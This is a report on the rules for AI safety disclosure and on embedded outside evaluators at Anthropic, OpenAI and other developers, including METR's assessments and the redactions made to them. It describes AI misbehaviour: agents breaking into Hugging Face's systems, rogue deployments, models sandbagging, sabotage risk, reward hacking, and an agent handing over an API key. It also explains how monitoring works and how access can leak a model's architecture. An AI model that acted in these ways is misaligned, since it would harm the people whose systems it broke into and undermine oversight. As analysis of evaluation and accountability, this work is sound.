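The auditor also depends on the developer for work. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment conditional on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has some reason to be accommodating.

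The penalties in Illinois, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are also small for the companies most likely to pay them. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost the same company $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A developer that considered a record very damaging might well prefer the Illinois penalty to disclosure, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

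### California's rules for auditors

California does not require AI developers to undergo audits, but on 9 September 2026 it adopted two laws about AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these organisations "super-auditors" that could assess whether a model does better than the legal minimum. SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire one.

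These organisations must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their standards and methods. They may redact the reports for the same reasons as a developer under SB 53, but must explain their redactions and keep the full text for five years. Auditors have a good reason to redact their methods, because a developer that knows the test questions in advance can train its model to pass. However, the agency also receives the redacted version, so officials may not learn in full how an auditor's methods have changed since they approved the auditor. The agency must consider cybersecurity lapses when it writes its procedures for suspending auditors.

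Under AB 1405, from January 2029, only auditors who register with the state may offer or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor to give the audited company a report that describes any material gaps in the evidence or access. If the imaginary developer refused to show its test records, the auditor would have to say so. But AB 1405 does not require the company to publish the report or send it to a regulator, so the disclosure would mainly help a board member, insurer or customer who knew to ask for a copy.

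AB 1405 allows registered auditors to redact trade secrets from the operating procedures they file with the state. It does not give the audited company a similar right to redact the auditor's report. Such a right would make little sense because the company is the report's main reader.

Earlier drafts would have restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information. The final law has no such clause for auditors in general, so developers will have to protect themselves by contract, although accountants also have professional confidentiality rules. Lawmakers also weakened a proposed ban on auditors working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only stops auditors from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, and does not stop them from later joining a rival developer.

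### Reviews with fewer public rules

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a review in which developers would give the government access to powerful AI models for up to 30 days before release. The White House later said it would keep the group's framework secret, according to De Mooy. This secrecy covers the government's own rules for inspection, whereas the state laws deal with what developers may withhold.

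A developer can legally refuse to take part, since the order created no binding duty. De Mooy thinks AI companies have probably decided that resisting would harm them more than complying. The export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline that same month must have made the consequences of a dispute easier to imagine. The process has no published standard of evidence or right of appeal, so a company that received an unfavourable decision would have little basis for challenging it.

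De Mooy accepts that the government should keep some technical findings secret. She argues that it should still tell the developer its reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and let the developer appeal to another authority. She also wants the government to disclose that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. The strongest objection is that announcing restrictions could reveal to rivals that a model has an unusual ability, but rivals would often guess this anyway when a planned release failed to appear. An attacker also gains nothing from knowing how many days a review took.

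The agreements on government testing are older and also voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The institute announced that it would have access to major new models before and after release, but it did not publish the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell what a company may refuse to show or who settles a dispute over a report. Days after Trump signed the executive order, his administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models, which would keep even redacted findings from the public.

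The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more public but no easier to enforce. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that withheld records from its auditor would break a public promise but face no legal penalty under the Accord.

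### When American law protects a secret, and when the government must pay

Developers that share information with the federal government have some protection even without a special AI law. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agency records, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The company doesn't have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

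The exemption does not stop officials from reading the information. California and Illinois offer broader protection by exempting whole categories of AI safety reports from their own public records laws. This is simpler to administer, but it may also cover much information in incident reports that is neither dangerous nor commercially valuable.

A second limit comes from the Constitution, which requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish some of its test data and use the data when considering competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets could be property, but held that Monsanto's rights depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data.

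Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed protection for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking of property. Under a new law from October 1978, companies knew in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto could accept those terms or not sell its pesticides in the United States, so disclosure on those terms was not a taking. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block disclosure.

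This suggests that lawmakers should announce any plan to publish an AI developer's information before collecting it. But notice may not always be enough. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' secret ingredient lists public, even though the companies knew the law's terms. Both cases concerned disclosure beyond the regulator's own safety review, so they give a developer a much weaker argument against an inspector who reads a secret and keeps it confidential.

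### The rules side by side

| Rule | Permitted grounds for withholding | Required justification | Reader of the full text | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No trade-secret ground against the Commission; probably legal advice | A provider must answer a valid request | The Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | In public summaries, commercial sensitivity and protection of safeguards | None stated for each removal | The AI Office, subject to national security law | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act |
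| California SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Character and reason, as far as secrecy allows | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Nature and reason, where possible | The developer; an earlier right of access for officials appears to have gone | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | The developer and its auditor | $1 million, then $3 million |
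| California SB 813 | Same as SB 53, for the auditor's annual reports | Same as SB 53 | The auditor | Loss of the state's designation |
| California AB 1405 | Trade secrets in the auditor's operating procedures | None for those redactions; audit reports must state gaps in access | The auditor and the audited company | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not public | Not public | Not public | None in the order; participation is voluntary |
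| Federal testing agreements | Full terms not public | Full terms not public | Depends on the agreement | No statutory fine |
| White House Accord | Left to the companies and their auditors | No legal duty | Depends on the auditor's contract | None |

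## Who may see which information inside an AI company?

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to read what an AI developer has redacted, but evaluators invited by a company have no such right. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms for embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies' offices. The terms set how closely the evaluators may examine a model, which documents and employees they may consult, and what they may publish.

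A company can give outsiders access to a model but restrict what they publish about it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the nonprofit research lab will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but will not be allowed to publish results about it.

### How deeply an evaluator can look

An evaluator with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers, sometimes together with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token. An evaluator with white-box access can examine all the model's internal calculations and retrain it, for example to find out what it will do once it no longer refuses requests.

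A black-box test can miss a dangerous ability, because a model that answers a question about pathogens poorly may either lack the knowledge or be withholding it. Reading the model's chain of thought can help an evaluator tell which, and retraining can stop the model from withholding what it has learned.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code does not say what any of these involves, so *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a level of access for each.

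| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

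The levels are only a proposal. Choosing between them is slightly circular because it requires an advance estimate of how capable a new model is, which is partly what the evaluator is there to find out. A developer that underestimates its model would also give evaluators less chance to correct the mistake.

The length of evaluators' access matters as well as its depth. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more than 20 working days, evaluators could design new tests and repeat those with doubtful results, but a long evaluation takes up employees' time and may delay a release.

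### What deeper access gives away

Even grey-box access can reveal part of a model's architecture. At each step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a large table, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h contains 8,000 numbers. For each prompt, the model calculates a list of 100,000 scores from the 8,000 numbers in h. If an evaluator collects the lists for 10,000 different prompts, only about 8,000 will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. Counting the independent lists therefore reveals the length of h, known as the model's width. The method also works on the probabilities that an evaluator normally sees, because they are a simple transformation of the scores. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 research that used such probabilities to recover details of a model's size and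 architecture.

White-box access carries a greater risk of misuse than more limited access. An evaluator who retrains a model to remove its refusals, or who learns how its filters work, has information that would help an attacker. A malicious evaluator could also use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

Companies can reduce these risks with structured access, in which evaluators use white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the company's machines. They can also issue temporary accounts, log what evaluators do and keep sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably control the risks. But they base this view largely on experience in other industries, and they acknowledge that AI companies may not have the staff to carry out the measures.

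Even deep access to a finished model can come too late to catch a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the last checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from training) could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an evaluator has to be inside the company to check those.

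### What the companies first asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter. According to Reuters, more than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Protection matters because a company may not invite back an evaluator that publishes bad news.

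In private negotiations, the companies were less open than they had promised to be in September. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Another source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

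Anthropic replied that the claim did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

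These replies are consistent with much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. The meaning of OpenAI's answer depends on what it counts as confidential, because a company that can remove the evidence for a finding can weaken the finding without removing it. However, Reuters's sources were anonymous, and the companies' positions were changing from week to week.

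Even without a veto, a company has influence over evaluators who want to keep their access. After investigating the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research said they had considered the risk that their report would deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They said this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but they stood by its findings.

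### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for METR's access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

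Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits to METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, including these three. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the missing information. Readers would then know about the dispute but could not settle it.

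Excluding information about architecture could leave a gap in METR's work. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so anyone monitoring its chain of thought would miss more. METR might notice the effect in its own tests, but it would find the problem much more easily if an engineer could explain the design.

METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Reuters reports that those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR has publication rights similar to the middle tier's and much greater access.

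SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. This lets the two build trust gradually, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic in its first report. Preventing leaks doesn't easily explain why the evaluators who know the fewest secrets have the least freedom to publish.

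Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Bank examiners have legal authority and banks cannot choose them, whereas Anthropic selected METR and gave it access voluntarily. Anthropic recognises the risk of a conflict of interest and, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, wants evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding its shares or taking its money.

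### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these resources include source code, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

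Apollo has the most detailed terms of the four. A team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will investigate whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

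OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, datasets, checkpoints and records of training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

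Apollo has less freedom to use what those employees say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that Apollo cannot publish information from staff discussions unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it ("formal attestation").

If an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can check the monitoring records and publish any gap it finds. If the records are missing or outside the agreed scope, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

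The rule gives OpenAI some protection against rumours and misunderstandings, since an employee may be wrong about what another team did. It works badly when the employee's account is the only evidence. A request for confirmation could also reveal who had talked to Apollo, so employees may be less candid. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is therefore important, though a refusal would be a reason to investigate further rather than proof that the employee was right.

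Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Its staff can read raw chains of thought, selected tests and many old transcripts. They can request more, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team.

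OpenAI can request redactions of Transluce's report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. This partly makes up for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because at least one group outside management will know what Transluce found. The public will not see those results, and most outside researchers cannot test these models themselves.

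METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The agreed access includes checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and METR can set its own priorities within that access. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring systems.

Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models and help debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It could still make the models safer, but Goodfire will be helping to develop the systems it is supposed to assess.

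### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Before OpenAI's announcement, Transluce said that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

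Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the footnote was written by OpenAI.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said embedded evaluators would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI said they could also ask to talk to other employees. It told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Transluce also expects broader access in a second assessment early in 2027.

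The agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and could not read the company's messages would struggle to do an ordinary job. Still, the access goes well beyond testing a finished model for a few days, and both Apollo and Transluce can publish the limits they worked under. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements and still hold OpenAI to what Altman promised.

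### Google, Meta and xAI

According to The Decoder, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models for a study it published in May 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies also supplied raw chains of thought and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

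This gave METR a view across four competitors that no single company could have provided. But each company had to approve the release of its own secrets, which gave it more power than a right to request narrow redactions would have.

Google, Meta and xAI committed to independent evaluation when they signed the White House Accord in September, but none appears to have published terms for embedded evaluators comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. xAI also does not appear to have taken part in METR's study, so it is especially hard to tell what an outsider would be allowed to see there.

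### When the evaluator is the leak

An evaluator who learns secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target for thieves. METR lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the unreleased model's answers, and even they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display or a bet on a public prediction market. Even denying that METR has access to a model can leak information, because people can then draw conclusions when METR declines to deny it.

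In March 2026, in one of METR's two security incidents that year, attackers stole an API key from a researcher's personal server. A flaw had disabled an application's login check, and an attacker got the key by asking an AI agent on the server for it. Because METR separated staff by project, the researcher had no access to sensitive information, which limited the damage.

The second incident was more worrying. METR had accidentally put some output from sensitive models in a database behind a public website, where a bug made it possible to read unpublished data. An independent security researcher reported the bug. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models probed the same part of the site, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public applications from its internal systems. An AI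 company would still have good reason to keep its most sensitive files on its own premises.

How much risk a few evaluators add depends on how many people already know the secret. If n people know it and each has a probability p of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, a figure chosen only for illustration. For a training method known to 300 employees, the chance of a leak is 25.9%, and adding six evaluators raises it to 26.4%. For a secret known to only ten employees, adding six evaluators raises the chance from 1.0% to 1.6%. If evaluators were five times as likely as employees to leak, the chances with evaluators included would be 28.1% and 3.9%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently of one another. It suggests that companies should concentrate on protecting the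 few secrets that hardly anyone inside knows, because the case for withholding information that hundreds of employees share is much weaker.

In October, companies and evaluators discussed a ban on serving at two AI companies at once. The ban would have to apply to individuals rather than whole organisations, because METR has staff at Anthropic and plans to assess OpenAI's models too. If it covered whole organisations, companies would quickly run out of experienced evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually require someone to wait before moving to a competitor.

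The negotiators also discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work. Observers could stop someone from copying code, but few employees would criticise their managers with a colleague listening. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A company could reasonably supervise evaluators while they read source code but let them interview employees in private.

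Employees who talk to outsiders take a risk. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had sent a document on safety and security to three outside researchers for comment, after removing sensitive details. OpenAI said the security concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his departure, and it disputed many of his later claims about the company. Clear terms for evaluators would help employees know in advance what they may share and with whom.

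### Who sees what

In the table below, "agreed" marks access or limits that a company has accepted, "law" marks a legal rule, and "proposed" marks recommendations that companies have not generally adopted. Companies rarely publish their internal permissions, so the staff column lists the people who would normally need the information. "The Commission" is the European Commission.

| Information | Company staff | Embedded evaluator | Regulator | Public |
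|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Engineers who train or run the model | Agreed: use of selected unreleased models and checkpoints. Proposed: white-box tools that leave the weights with the company | Law: the Commission can demand technical access, possibly including weights | Nothing agreed for closed models |
| Architecture | Research and engineering teams | Agreed: off limits to METR at Anthropic | Law: the Commission, on request | Nothing agreed |
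| Training methods and data | Research teams | Agreed: relevant code, datasets and records for Apollo at OpenAI. Proposed: whatever an employee studying the same question could see | Law: the Commission, on request | Law: a summary of training data in the EU |
| Training compute | Engineers, planners and finance staff | Proposed: allocation logs and records of training runs | Law: the Commission, on request | Nothing agreed |
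| Test results for unreleased models | Safety and product teams | Agreed: selected models for METR, Apollo and Transluce | Law: the Commission, on request; California receives summaries of risks from internal use | Agreed: METR can publish findings at Anthropic, with redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models |
| Safeguards and unpatched weaknesses | Safety and security teams | Agreed: monitoring records for METR and monitoring systems for Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed: Anthropic tells US officials about significant ways around its safeguards | Proposed: details once the company has fixed the weakness |
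| What employees say | Colleagues | Agreed: open conversation with METR at Anthropic; approved staff for Apollo at OpenAI. Proposed: private interviews | Law: California protects certain safety staff who report violations | Agreed: Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Customer data | Staff authorised to handle it | Agreed: off limits to METR at Anthropic | Law: the Commission, only if strictly necessary | Nothing agreed |
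| Legally privileged material | Lawyers and the managers they advise | Agreed: off limits to METR at Anthropic | Law: the company can probably withhold it from the Commission | Nothing agreed |

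## What was withheld when outside evaluators worked inside AI companies?

Most of what outsiders know about how companies use these powers comes from METR, which did several assessments inside AI companies between August 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic removed only a few technical details from the report METR reviewed in 2025, and METR thought the deletions were reasonable. A year later, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

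### Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models could act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR a draft on 20 August, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on 28 October.

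METR read the unredacted report, as well as a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and samples of data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can make a model's written reasoning misleading. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR would probably have missed the problem if it had only read the draft.

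Other answers were harder to check. METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses to the checklist, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, meaning the computing power a model would have needed to perform as well if algorithms had not improved.

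Anthropic decided what to redact from its report but asked METR to comment publicly on those decisions. Anthropic removed technical details of how it filtered training data, how it trained its models, how one model generation differed from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. It marked each deletion in the text, so readers could see which arguments were incomplete.

METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons (misuse and commercial sensitivity) were sound, whether the public's interest in the information outweighed them, and whether any deletion mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified on balance. Only two deletions were material to its assessment: the estimated increase in effective compute for Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that these should stay secret,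 but got Anthropic to tell readers that METR had seen them. METR's agreement that the risk from Opus 4.1 was also low therefore rests partly on information that readers cannot see.

Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, and changed nothing. METR had only an informal understanding that the review was meant to catch leaks rather than approve conclusions, so its freedom to criticise depended partly on Anthropic's good faith. In March 2026, METR applied the same four tests to the redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

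### Four companies and a silent exit

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very hard to shut down.

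Each company gave METR access to its internal models, received a private report, and then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response to their comments.

METR did not list what the companies removed. It disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and said that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions. But it acknowledged that the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions because it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies.

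For the same reason, METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a real loss, because readers will learn little from the report about which of the four companies monitors its agents best. METR had an unusually good opportunity to find out.

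Any company could also have withdrawn silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR offered this option to encourage companies to join a pilot, and it may have been necessary. But outsiders could not tell a company that withdrew after a bad private report from one that never took part. The four companies in the report might therefore be safer than a typical AI developer, or at least more willing to be examined. METR stood by its conclusions but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

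### A short investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI. METR published the results on 26 August in a report whose title, as listed in METR's *Featured Research*, begins "Brief independent investigation".

The investigators reportedly planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, and received fuller transcripts only on their last visit. Evidence received that late is much less useful because investigators have no time to follow up on anything surprising. They also could not question the main model, and OpenAI could redact their report, but they stood by their findings.

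### Measuring how fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR had much longer for its next assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems help build better ones, which then help build still better ones, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders have trouble measuring this speedup because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

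This work was separate from the embedded-evaluator terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October, and the company's redaction rights were much broader than under those terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work on the project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its access included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had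 become. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR that it considered too sensitive to share. But Anthropic let METR work closely with two researchers who METR believed were the best informed at the company about measuring acceleration.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is a judgement by METR's staff, some of whom disagreed, not a statistical confidence interval.

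Anthropic combines many test scores into a single index, adapted from one by the research organisation Epoch AI. In the main published measurement, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

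The estimated acceleration depends on the earlier rate of progress used for comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks (standard tests) than its competitors' models. Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. The acceleration is 19 / 10 = 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, the acceleration is only 19 / 13.6 = 1.4.

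METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but with substantial uncertainty. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR found these reports hard to interpret. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish, so individual productivity can grow much more than the company's progress.

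### Most of the best evidence removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. It also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving a summarised list.

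METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR said that this table and descriptions elsewhere in the report covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to withhold.

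METR looked for bottlenecks that might soon stop Anthropic from accelerating, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It reported no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, Mowshowitz notes. METR also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Without that detail, readers cannot tell whether METR's latest view is likely to last longer than the previous ones.

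The redactions also limited how precisely METR could present its estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR warned that it might have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates had risen again recently, or overestimated it by relying on an index that favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

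In the same assessment, METR had access to a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. According to the public version, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version called it "plausible" that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

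The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and Anthropic had a reason to lean towards a lower number. But most people would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean the company had ruled out a doubling. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold.

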